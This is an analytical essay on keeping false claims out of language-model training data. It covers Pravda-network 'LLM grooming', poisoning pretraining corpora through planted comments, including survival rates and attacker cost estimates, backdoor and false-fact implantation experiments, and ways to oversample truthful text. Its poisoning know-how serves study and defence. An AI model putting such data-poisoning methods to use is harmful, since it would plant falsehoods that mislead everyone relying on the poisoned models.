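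A small language can be almost entirely a void. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages in the multilingual version of FineWeb. In each language, somewhat more than half of those state media pages came from state-controlled outlets. In English, state media made up just 0.19% of pages by 2025, but the proportion of those pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Reclassification explains only some of this rise, because the proportion still goes from 33% to 82% under the database's 2022 labels. Most of the last jump came after mid-2024, when independent outlets began blocking web crawlers in large numbers, so a corpus can evidently shift away from independent sources without anyone publishing more propaganda.

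### The Pravda network: training or live search

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to fill voids. Its roughly 150 sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and they put out over 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had already named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming".

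The network's content could reach a chatbot's answers through training, which changes the model itself, or through live search, which gives the model web pages as it answers. Accounts of the NewsGuard study often don't distinguish between the two. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard as writing that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which sounds like live search. The Alliance for Securing Democracy described the content as entering the training data in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*.

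Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a claim in order to flag it as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test, using 13 prompts on four chatbots and collecting 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited Pravda sites. Almost all the answers citing Pravda sites came from Copilot, and almost all were replies to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. They concluded that data voids explain these citations better than grooming does.

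Their numbers are a good reason to doubt the 33%, but voids and grooming don't seem to be mutually exclusive. A network that publishes millions of articles on obscure claims could be exploiting voids deliberately, and the researchers acknowledge that some voids may be artificial. We also can't learn much about training from a test of chatbots with live search. Someone would have to turn the search off and compare models whose training data ended before the network expanded with models whose training data ended after.

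*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), has the best direct evidence on training. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. To test whether propaganda in the archive ends up in a model, the lab gave Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of known articles. The model completed an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

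DFRLab could not run a meaningful test on Pravda articles because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of them were published. It also failed to get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl, so being in that archive is not enough to make a model reproduce a text. Completing an article from its first sentence is also different from affirming its claims when a user asks about them. DFRLab's statement that training data is already compromised is fair for the RT article, but for Pravda it remains a plausible prediction.

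Training on state media can change a model's answers. When Waight and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B additional pretraining on as few as 6,400 documents of Chinese state-coordinated media, its answers were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Documents concentrated at the end of training may have a larger effect than the same documents scattered among billions of others.

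Oversampling truthful text affects what the model learns in training, but it may not help much when the model is summarising a false page it has just retrieved. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues found that retrieving a country's state media shifted answers toward that country's claims. Blocking the offending sites from search is a more direct remedy for this problem. At least one developer chose to remove sources from the training data itself. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a model for 34 European languages, describes filtering out the Pravda network and outlets under European Union sanctions.

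But removing the sites doesn't remove everything they published. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia articles that cite the network, and Wikipedia is one of the sources a developer would be most likely to oversample.

### Planting claims in comment sections

False text can also appear on sites that nobody would think to block. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how much of the text planted in public comment sections would reach the training data. They sampled 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, replaced existing comments with planted ones in their own copies, and ran the pages through the filters used for Olmo 3.

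| Stage | Share that gets through | Share of all sampled pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives extraction of the text | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The final 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3, where Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents. The filters assess whole pages, so an absurd comment on a decent page gets through. One that got through in the simulation claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia. Some developers have a language model rewrite the pages to improve quality, but about two-thirds of planted opinions remained after rewriting.

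Graf and colleagues compare their estimate with earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages, or post about 6,300 comments if they targeted only pages with comment sections. But 250 is probably the wrong target for a false belief, because a false claim about vaccines has to compete with everything else the corpus contains about vaccines, whereas a rare trigger phrase appears in hardly any other text.

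In more relevant experiments, the researchers trained their own models, of up to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text mixed with a small amount of planted text favoring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. In the largest model, this rate rose from 52.5% to 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. After ordinary fine-tuning with no planted text, only 2 to 3 percentage points of the difference remained.

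If the effect depends on the attacker's share of the training tokens, reaching even 0.001% of a 6-trillion-token corpus would take 60 million tokens. At around 50 tokens per comment and the survival rates above, the attacker would have to post about 30 million comments. Shifting a large model's opinion this way therefore looks considerably harder than installing a backdoor.

The survival estimate has other limits, most of which suggest it is too high. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many comments spam protection would block. In a separate count of about 373,000 pages with comment systems, fewer than a quarter accepted comments without an account. Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of filters, and other developers may use stricter or looser ones.

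### Keeping the list up to date

A list of claims and the counts it is based on go out of date as new falsehoods appear. For example, a developer who checked Common Crawl for the English Pravda site in November 2024 would have found almost nothing.

The style of false text can also change. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 leaked documents from Russia's Social Design Agency, a company under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including a German project of about 200,000 pages. At least three such sites for Armenia went online before their hosting provider blocked them. If more such sites succeed, developers can no longer assume that neutral, encyclopedic prose is mostly accurate.

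It seems sensible to date every entry, repeat the counts before each large training run, and sample each new model's output. No training list can cover a rumour that starts after the training data ends, so a finished model will have to rely on search or its general caution for such rumours.

### Which claims are settled

Some claims on the list will be clearly true or false, some will concern empirical questions that nobody has resolved, and some will depend on values. FEVER, a set of human-written claims for testing fact-checking systems, has labels for supported claims, refuted claims, and claims without enough evidence. A list for oversampling needs at least that third label and another for value disputes.

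The claim that astronauts landed on the Moon is settled. Rock samples, reflectors that observatories still bounce lasers off, and tracking by other countries each support it independently, and it is hard to imagine a finding that would overturn all of this evidence.

The origin of COVID-19 is an open empirical question that some institutions treated as settled. In February 2021, Facebook began removing posts that said the virus was man-made. It stopped that May, as scientists and the US government called for further investigation. The same month, the fact-checking site PolitiFact withdrew a 2020 article that had rated the claim false. In January 2025, the CIA judged a laboratory-related origin more likely, with low confidence. In June 2025, a World Health Organization expert group said the available evidence favored spread from animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident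 because China had not shared the necessary information.

A developer who had oversampled the verdict of early 2021 could have trained a model to dismiss a possibility that is still open, and the model would have kept dismissing it after the verdict changed. Splitting the topic into separate claims would have helped. By the summer of 2021, US intelligence agencies had rejected the claim that someone built the virus as a weapon. The claim that it escaped from a laboratory studying natural viruses depends on different evidence, and truthful text about it should describe the evidence on each side and give a date.

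Whether a government should require children to have the measles vaccine is partly a question of values. Evidence is relevant, but people who agree about all the risks can still disagree about parental freedom. Territorial disputes often mix questions of fact and value. Li and colleagues note that Russian media stress who controls a territory, while Ukrainian media stress which country it is internationally recognized as belonging to. Truthful text can state both the fact that Russia controls Crimea and the fact that most states regard it as Ukrainian, without choosing between them.

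### Rules for deciding

Expert consensus is probably the best guide where many researchers have studied a question for years, as with vaccines and autism. But it forms slowly on new claims and is easy to confuse with the position of an official body. In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based, although large studies had repeatedly found no link. A developer that always followed the agency would have had to drop one of the clearest claims from its list.

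Fact-checkers are faster and publish their reasons, which a developer can check. But they choose which claims to check, and they occasionally get things wrong or have to withdraw a verdict.

Presenting both sides equally suits open questions, but on settled ones it defeats the purpose of oversampling truthful text, because including equal numbers of passages for and against a false claim makes half of the passages false. For the Moon landing, that might well be worse than leaving the data unchanged.

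Leaving a claim off the list is the cautious choice, and usually the right one for disputes about values. But it isn't neutral, because the model still learns whatever balance of views the web contains. In a data void, where little has been written about a topic, that balance favors whoever has published.

A workable policy would be to oversample a verdict only where specialists broadly agree and independent fact-checkers reach the same answer for reasons a developer can follow. This would leave out some true statements, but that seems reasonable because a mistake would reach everyone who asks the model about the subject.

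### Whether developers should decide at all

Developers already influence which claims their models output as true by choosing which sites to block, which pages count as high quality and how often to repeat those pages. A list of factual claims with a written reason for each would at least make some of those choices visible and let outsiders dispute individual entries.

The main objection is that a handful of companies would set the default answer for hundreds of millions of people, and that the method works equally well for a developer with an agenda. Elon Musk's plans for Grok, his company xAI's model, show why this worries people. The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* that Musk announced in June 2025 that Grok would rewrite the corpus of human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would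 then retrain the model on the result. He asked X users to contribute "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true.

If a correction is mistaken, oversampling would still leave accurate sources in the training data, whereas rewriting would replace them. If one model makes every correction, its mistakes will also tend to be consistent across the corpus. The experiments with coherent errors in the previous section suggest that training does little to favor the truth over such mistakes.

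xAI does not appear to have published any account of a Grok model trained on a rewritten corpus. What did appear, in October 2025, was Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, which San Antonio Observer's *Elon Musk Launches Grokipedia As An Alternative To 'Woke' Wikipedia* describes as promising "AI-verified facts" in place of human editors. According to Lawfare, changes that Grok itself proposed overtook those from humans around January 2026, and some proposed edits later sat in the review queue for more than six weeks. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok accepts about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people. An acceptance rate doesn't reveal whether the accepted edits were correct, and a model that reviews its own work is likely to miss the errors it made in the first place.

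Government rules also affect these choices. In the European Union, sanctions rule out some sources, and *TildeOpen LLM* describes excluding the sanctioned outlets as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, truth-seeking models give accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

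The order governs what agencies buy and doesn't prescribe a training mixture. Its definition of truthfulness is compatible with everything above, including the separate treatment of open questions. The neutrality requirement is more contentious, because the order lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma and so takes a side in a dispute about values. It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Under that rule, a developer could fairly easily defend a published list of settled facts, but would find it much harder to defend oversampling one side of a moral argument.

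## Choosing and writing the truthful texts

Once developers have a list of settled claims, they need passages that state the truth about each one. Some of these passages already exist and only need a higher mixture weight. Someone has to write new passages for data voids and for registers, such as forum posts, where accurate text is rare.

### Where accurate text can come from

Encyclopedias are the easiest place to start because they cover almost every topic on the list and Wikipedia's licence allows reuse. But their articles are all written in the same neutral style, so oversampling them mostly helps people who ask questions in that style. They also tend to describe a subject without correcting misconceptions about it. And anyone can edit Wikipedia, which is how citations of the Pravda network got into it.

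Scientific reviews are better for medical claims, because they weigh many studies together and state how strong the evidence is. However, they go out of date, and their cautious wording can mislead. Reviewers who find that a vaccine doesn't cause a disease often write that there was "no evidence of an association". Most readers take that to mean the question is still open, and a model that learns the phrasing may hedge on a settled claim.

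Official records, such as mission transcripts and vote counts, contain details that exist nowhere else. But an authentic record can still mislead. VAERS, the US government's database of health problems reported after vaccination, accepts reports from anyone, and an entry doesn't mean the vaccine caused the problem.

Fact-checks address a claim in the words people use to make it and explain what is wrong with it. None of the other sources does this reliably. However, fact-checks are scarce outside the major languages. They also repeat the claim they reject, which is a serious drawback in training text.

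Text written by a language model can fill most of the gaps, because a developer can ask for any topic, register or language. It is also cheap: in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a model write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each on a single topic for roughly 80 dollars, or 16 with a smaller model. They planted false facts in these documents to measure how firmly a model would come to hold them, but the same procedure can produce text about true claims.

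Their material also shows how such text can go wrong. One training example gives 450°F as the temperature for baking cakes, when the usual temperature is 350°F, and lists a standard baking textbook among its supporting references. A model writing persuasively for a true claim could invent support in the same way, and would then be defending a true conclusion with false evidence. If one model writes all the text, its errors are also likely to be consistent with each other.

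Developers therefore have to check what the model wrote. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) used a procedure built for a different purpose that would suit this job. Software splits a passage into single claims, a model judges whether a reference text supports each claim, and another model joins the supported claims back together. The check is only as good as the reference, because it discards true claims that the reference omits. A person should also read the result when the claims could do real harm.

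### Style, spelling and agreement with other texts

When two texts contradict each other, a model may learn more from one because of how it is written. *Formality is Favored* tested this in 2024 with 1,000 invented people, so that the model's prior knowledge could not interfere. Each person had two sets of biographies that disagreed on every fact: date and place of birth, university, major and employer. One set might be written like a newspaper and the other like a novel, with five wordings of each. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, on both sets. They then checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability in a short, plain sentence.

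| Preferred text | Competing text | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |

Newspapers and scientific reports tied. Each fact had only two versions, so a pairwise score is a fair measure. Newspapers beat novels in 80.1% of comparisons on birth dates but in only 55.0% on employers. They still won 64.8% of comparisons when the test sentences read like a novel, so the preference didn't depend on the style of the test. Three other models of about the same size also preferred newspapers to social media, by margins of 57.2% to 77.3%.

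The researchers suspected that models prefer newspaper prose because newspapers agree with other text more often than novels do. To test this, they took biographies written in no particular style and began each with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups, A and B. For some of the people, they added more biographies that named no newspaper and matched either group A's version or group B's. For everyone else, there was only one biography from each group.

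When the added texts supported the two groups equally, 5 to 5, the model chose group A's version close to 50% of the time for the remaining people. As the share of texts supporting A rose, the model chose A's version more often, even for people about whom nothing else in the data supported A. At a ratio of 9 to 1, this preference kept growing until about the tenth pass through the data. The effect also appeared when the groups differed only in whether a volume number in the citation was below or above 1,000.

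The same treatment removed the preference for newspapers over novels. The score fell to about 50% when both had equal outside support, and the preference reversed when the novels had nine times as much support as the newspapers.

So a formal style seems to help because formal texts in the training data are usually reliable, and developers can change which styles are reliable in that data. Accurate forum posts may start at a slight disadvantage, but they should gain influence as the model trains on other forum posts that agree with the rest of the data. Propaganda that imitates a reference work also gains influence, because real reference works are usually reliable.

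These experiments fine-tuned models that are now old on synthetic data. Slocum and colleagues later ran a related test on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B and found smaller effects. Whether their documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all made no difference to what the model learned. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken learning on some tests, mainly one that gave the model highly technical descriptions. The test wasn't a strict replication, because the documents competed with what the model had learned in pretraining rather than with other documents in the same data. Still, the results suggest that writers needn't put much effort into citing prestigious names.

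Slocum and colleagues began with deliberately poor documents that were vague, sometimes contradicted one another and contained leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent and stating the fact plainly led to large improvements, but making them look realistic helped much less.

### Varied wording

The easiest way to oversample a good paragraph is to repeat it, but repetition teaches the model one sequence of words. If the only relevant sentence in the training data is "A rod along the top edge held the flag out," a model can learn to predict the end of that sentence from its beginning. But someone who asks why the flag was waving doesn't mention a rod or an edge, so the question gives the model little to connect with the answer.

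Allen-Zhu and Li studied this problem in 2023 with synthetic biographies. As *Formality is Favored* reports, they found that paraphrasing the facts during pretraining substantially improved a model's answers to questions about those facts.

Paraphrase alone has limits. Slocum and colleagues fixed the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. The sets ranged from paraphrases of a single description to documents generated from many different instructions, which could be for news articles, textbook chapters or academic papers. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the fact, but it helped a lot on tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

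Paraphrases may be enough to teach a model to correctly answer direct questions about common misconceptions, such as "Did NASA fake the Moon landing?" A developer who also wants the model to write accurate lesson plans and film scripts will need a wider range of documents.

Variety also seems to matter more when a claim is unlikely given what the model has already learned. In another comparison, Slocum and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on either 40,000 different documents or 2,000 documents repeated twenty times. For plausible claims, repetition did no harm. For one highly implausible claim, it reduced the share of answers that agreed with the claim from 80% to 50%. A model may well assign a higher probability to a popular misconception than to the truth, so accurate text about the misconception might need more variety.

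Slocum and colleagues had a model list types of document, list ideas for each type, write the documents, and then criticise and revise them. One round of revision improved the results, but a second did not. These documents also taught the fact better than the same amount of plain explanatory text.

Any rewrite can introduce errors. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) includes instructions meant to prevent this when a model rewords a question and its answer. The model may change the wording and sentence structure but not the facts. It must not replace key names with synonyms or add details that the original doesn't state or imply, and it must copy exactly any fact it is unsure about. These rules are sensible for paraphrases, but they can't be applied in the same way to whole new documents, because an article needs surrounding detail that a one-sentence fact doesn't supply. Developers most need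 to check that added detail.

### When reference text leads to more errors

Newman and colleagues reported a result that seems at first to count against adding reference text. They fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters to write biographies, plot summaries and definitions of medical terms. Some of the training text came from Wikipedia, and the rest was the model's own answers with claims that looked false filtered out. One version of the filter compared each claim with Wikipedia, and the other used a probe of the model's internal activations to estimate whether the claim was true.

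They then asked about people, stories and terms that had not appeared in the fine-tuning data, and measured what percentage of the claims in each answer Wikipedia supported. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Fine-tuning text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Own answers, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
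| Own answers, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The probe let through more errors than the comparison with Wikipedia did, but it produced the more accurate model. Training Llama-2 on Wikipedia plot summaries reduced its accuracy on plots from 47.4% to 25.8%.

Newman and colleagues think the cause is unfamiliar material. A Wikipedia biography contains facts the model has never properly learned, and training it to write them may teach it to make confident statements about things it doesn't know. Filtering the Wikipedia text to remove claims that the probe rejected raised Mistral's accuracy on biographies from 54.9% to 66.9%, which supports this explanation.

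Part of the improvement came from making fewer claims. The average biography shrank from about 63 claims to about 10, and Mistral's refusal rate rose from 1% to 29%. When the researchers cut claims at random from the model's own answers, accuracy still rose to 53.4%, about half of the total gain. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also reports that training on plot summaries raised accuracy on biographies to 68.6%, with refusals at 44.5%. Plot summaries contain little information about the people in the biographies, so the model must have learned something more like caution.

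This evidence concerns invented falsehoods rather than copied ones. The test questions were about people and terms outside the fine-tuning data, whereas oversampling is meant to change answers about claims that the added text covers. A model's own answers also can't supply a correction it has never learned. If the model has learned a misconception as fact, a filter based on its internal signals may well keep the misconception.

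Given this result, it makes sense to present reference text as documents to learn from, many times and in many forms, and to be wary of using it as model answers in a short fine-tuning run. The result is also a reason to leave out obscure details that the correction doesn't need.

### Corrections that repeat the false claim

A typical fact-check on vaccines and autism puts the claim in its headline, repeats it in the opening paragraph and quotes several people who believe it. Next-token training trains the model to predict those words like any others, regardless of what the article concludes. The article also repeatedly uses "vaccines" and "autism" together, and such co-occurrence was the strongest influence that Elazar and colleagues measured.

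An explicit warning doesn't necessarily help. When Slocum and colleagues labelled their training documents as false, the label weakened the model's belief in what they called egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, but not in claims that were merely wrong, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. Warning the model after training worked little better. Its belief fell only slightly when they told it that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should reason from first principles.

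*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately fine-tuning models on labelled falsehoods, a method it calls "model immunization". A developer marks each false claim as false and pairs it with a correction, and these examples make up 5–10% of the fine-tuning tokens. The experiment added 1,611 claims from fact-checkers to 30,609 ordinary question-and-answer pairs. Across four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, the average TruthfulQA score rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%.

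Larger doses raised the rejection rate in Mistral-7B, from 64.5% at a dose of 2% to 79.0% at 5% and 83.5% at 10%. At 20% the rate rose only to 85.0%, while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from the original 58.4% to 55.2%. Training on health claims alone produced rejection rates of 84.2% on health, 68.5% on science and 61.8% on politics.

These numbers are hard to interpret because Raza and colleagues compared the trained models only with the originals. They did not train one matched control on the ordinary questions alone and another on the corrections without the false claims. They also report no results for true claims. A model that rejected every statement would score 100% on their rejection test, and would probably do well on TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. They list excessive refusal as an open risk but did not measure it.

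In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with the missing control. They trained two models on 249 false notices, such as fraudulent requests for payment, each paired with a refusal, and 249 genuine notices, each paired with the appropriate action. The control models saw only genuine notices, for the same amount of training. Learning from the false notices reduced harmful actions in response to real scams and false claims from archives when the model first rated each message's credibility. Without the rating step, the protection was weaker, and in one of the two models it varied from run to run. The experiment measured how models act on messages they receive rather than what they affirm about the world, but it makes the results of Raza and colleagues more believable.

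The success of immunization is consistent with the failure of the "false" label, because the models were learning to write different things. In the immunization data, the model learns to respond to a false claim by writing the correction. Slocum and colleagues trained their model to write whole documents that argued for the claim, with about 500 tokens of supporting detail and only a few words labelling it as false.

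Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they planted a fact through conversations instead of documents, it took hold more firmly if the model was trained to produce the user's messages as well as the replies. To avoid reinforcing a claim that a text quotes in order to correct it, developers can leave the claim out of the loss. The claim then still serves as context for the correction, but the model isn't trained to produce it.

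A real fact-check falls between the two designs, since it repeats the claim but spends most of its length explaining why the claim is wrong. Neither group tested such text. Until someone does, it seems safer to rewrite fact-checks than to give the originals extra weight. A rewritten version can open with the true account, mention the false claim at most once, and reject it in the same sentence.

### Labels and tags

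Developers can also mark reliable text instead of warning about unreliable text, for example with a short tag at the start of each document. The experiment with invented newspapers shows that models can learn what such a mark means from how well the marked text agrees with other texts. A newspaper's name became informative to LLaMA-2 only after other texts had repeatedly agreed with the text under that name.

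Sutradhar and Roger (2026) took this much further in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on documents about thousands of invented facts, each preceded by a tag containing its fact. They then put a new fact in the tag and asked simple questions about it. The original model treated the new fact as its own knowledge in 9% of answers. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The model had learned a general rule about the tag that applied to facts that were not in its training documents. Its new beliefs were less stable than those produced by training on a fact directly, particularly when a user pushed back.

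They also added documents with true facts in the tag, because otherwise the model might have learned to treat the tag as a sign that something false was coming. Similarly, if a reliability tag appeared only on articles that correct misconceptions, the model could learn to expect a misconception after it. Placing the tag on all kinds of accurate text, including text on undisputed subjects, should prevent this.

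However, tagging documents doesn't confine what a model learns from them to contexts where the tag appears. Slocum and colleagues put a meaningless tag at the start of each of their false documents and mixed in an equal number of ordinary, untagged web pages. The trained models were less likely to bring up the planted fact in unrelated conversations, but they believed it almost as firmly. Tagged truthful text should therefore also benefit people who never use the tag, but tagging false text as "unreliable" is unlikely to stop a model from learning its content.

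### One claim, written badly and well

Take the claim that the flag on the Moon was waving in a wind. A careless correction might read like this:

> Did NASA fake the Moon landing? Millions of people believe that NASA faked the Moon landing. Their best evidence is the American flag, which waves in the wind even though the Moon has no air. They say NASA filmed the scene in a studio, where a draught moved the cloth. Experts have thoroughly debunked this theory.

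Most of this passage trains a model to write the conspiracy theory. It also states, in the writer's own voice, that the flag waves in the wind. The last sentence rejects the theory without giving a reason, so a model that memorised every word would still have no other explanation for the flag. If software splits the document just before that sentence to fit a fixed length, the part before the split is false text with no correction.

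A better version explains what happened:

> The flag that the Apollo 11 crew planted in July 1969 hung from a horizontal rod along its top edge. NASA added the rod because a flag on the airless Moon would otherwise have hung limp. The astronauts could not pull the rod out to its full length, so the cloth stayed bunched, and in photographs the folds look like ripples. The flag swung while they twisted the pole into the ground, and it kept swinging briefly after they let go because there was no air to slow it.

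This never mentions a hoax, but it answers the question that leads people to suspect one. It is still encyclopedic prose, so the same facts also need to appear in the register where the false claim is most common:

> nah it's not wind, there's a rod through the top of the flag. they couldn't get it to extend all the way so the cloth bunched up, that's the "ripple" in the photos. watch the video after they let go, it swings for a bit and then just hangs there

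The forum version does deny the claim, but only once, and it gives the reason in the same sentence. Other versions should answer someone who asks why the flag is waving, since many people will ask it that way. In those versions, the false premise should be in the question, and only the answer should count toward the loss.

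## How much truthful text is needed

Developers can measure the amount of truthful text in three ways, and each leads to a different estimate of how much is needed. For the invented claim with 6,000 false passages and 4,000 truthful ones, the ratio of true to false text is 2 to 3. The number of exposures, meaning the times the model trains on a truthful passage, is 4,000. If each passage is 500 tokens long and the corpus has 6 trillion tokens, the truthful passages contain 2 million tokens, or about 0.00003% of the corpus.

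If developers double the corpus with text on other subjects, the share of the corpus that is truthful text about a claim halves, while the number of truthful documents and their ratio to false ones stay the same. The amount of truthful text needed therefore depends on which quantity a model responds to. If it is the ratio, a popular falsehood needs far more truthful text than an obscure one. If it is the number, a similar number of documents, a few hundred or a few thousand, should be enough for any claim. If it is the share, developers need more truthful text whenever the corpus grows.

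### Changing the ratio

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the balance of true and false text. They took models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and continued pretraining them on texts about 52 simple facts, such as the capital of France and the atomic number of gold. Each fact had a true answer and a plausible wrong one, such as cheetah and tiger for the fastest animal. The texts imitated social media, encyclopedias, news, forums and academic writing, and the researchers made 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of them false. They then asked the models about the facts in several formats and counted an answer as ambiguous if it matched neither the true answer nor the wrong one.

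| False text in training | False answers | False share of the answers that took a side |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | roughly 7–14% |
| 50% | 27–33% | roughly 36–51% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, up to about 64% | roughly 70% or more |

The last column gives the estimated share of false answers after excluding ambiguous ones, which typically made up 25–35% of the total. Exact figures are available for one model, the 3-billion-parameter version trained on 10% false text. Its answers were 8% false, 64% correct and 28% ambiguous, so 11% of its unambiguous answers were false.

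The abstract of *Layer of Truth* makes these results sound worse than they are. It says that training on text that was 50–100% false turned more than 55% of responses false, but at 50% the figure was about half that. Only the models trained on 90% or 100% false text passed 55%.

The false shares are surprisingly close to those expected from a model that reproduces frequencies. That is encouraging for the formula, but the averages could hide large differences between facts. Churina and colleagues found that a model's answers about individual facts tended to stay the same for a long stretch of training and then flip abruptly, and that for some facts they did not flip at any dose. An average of 10% could therefore mean that the answers flipped completely for a few facts and hardly changed for the others. A developer who reached a 9-to-1 ratio on every claim might still find a few claims that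 the model nearly always gets wrong.

A second measurement also makes the even split look less safe. At the end of training, the researchers compared the scores that the 3-billion-parameter model gave to the first token of the true and false answers. With equal amounts of true and false text, the false answer's first token scored 1.5 logits higher on average, a difference that makes it about 4.5 times as probable as the true one's. The difference varied widely across facts, but matching the false text one for one with true text evidently did not protect facts that the model had known at the start.

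These ratios may not apply to pretraining. The models already knew the facts, so their earlier training favored the truth. For a popular misconception, earlier training may favor the falsehood, and a ratio that kept the models answering that Paris is the capital of France might not be enough to correct the false answer. The ratios could also be higher than pretraining requires, because the corpus contained only texts about the 52 facts. Each model trained on about 12 million tokens (1,024 per step for about 12,000 steps), or around 900 short texts per fact. Texts scattered through trillions of tokens would probably have a weaker effect.

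The experiment also can't separate the effect of the ratio of true to false texts from the effect of the number of false texts. Because the total amount of text stayed the same, a model trained on 10% false text saw about 90 false texts per fact, and a model trained on 100% saw about 900. The low rate of false answers at 10% could come from having nine true texts for every false one or from having fewer false texts. Telling these apart would require keeping the number of false texts constant and adding true ones, as oversampling does.

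When all the text was false, the models' preferences visibly shifted after about 1,000 steps. *Layer of Truth* equates this with 100,000 tokens, but 1,000 steps of 1,024 tokens make about a million. By then the models had trained on roughly 80 texts per fact, all repeating the same wrong answer with nothing to contradict it.

Training on such a narrow corpus also weakened the models' common-sense reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter model's scores on HellaSwag, a test of this ability, fell from 0.529 to averages between 0.367 and 0.408. Churina and colleagues attribute the drop to the false text, but their control model, trained the same way on only true text, lost about as much (about 0.15 to 0.17 by the later checkpoints). They ran no such control for the 7-billion-parameter model, which lost more. Truthful text can apparently do the same harm if a model is trained on nothing else for long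 enough.

### Small doses of false text

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a model's training data, seems to suggest that the proportion of planted text hardly matters. In several experiments, planting a tiny fraction of the corpus changed what a model produced. If a small amount of false text can have this effect, perhaps a small amount of truthful text could too.

The best-known medical example is a study by Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that the models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so ordinary testing would have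 missed the problem.

One million tokens is 0.001% of that corpus, but it must have been a much larger fraction of the text about vaccines. By the formula, adding false passages to a topic that already has plenty of true ones should raise the rate of false output slightly. The small increase of 4.8% is therefore compatible with the outcome depending on the ratio. It would be evidence against this only if the same 2,000 articles had had as large an effect on a topic with ten times as much accurate text.

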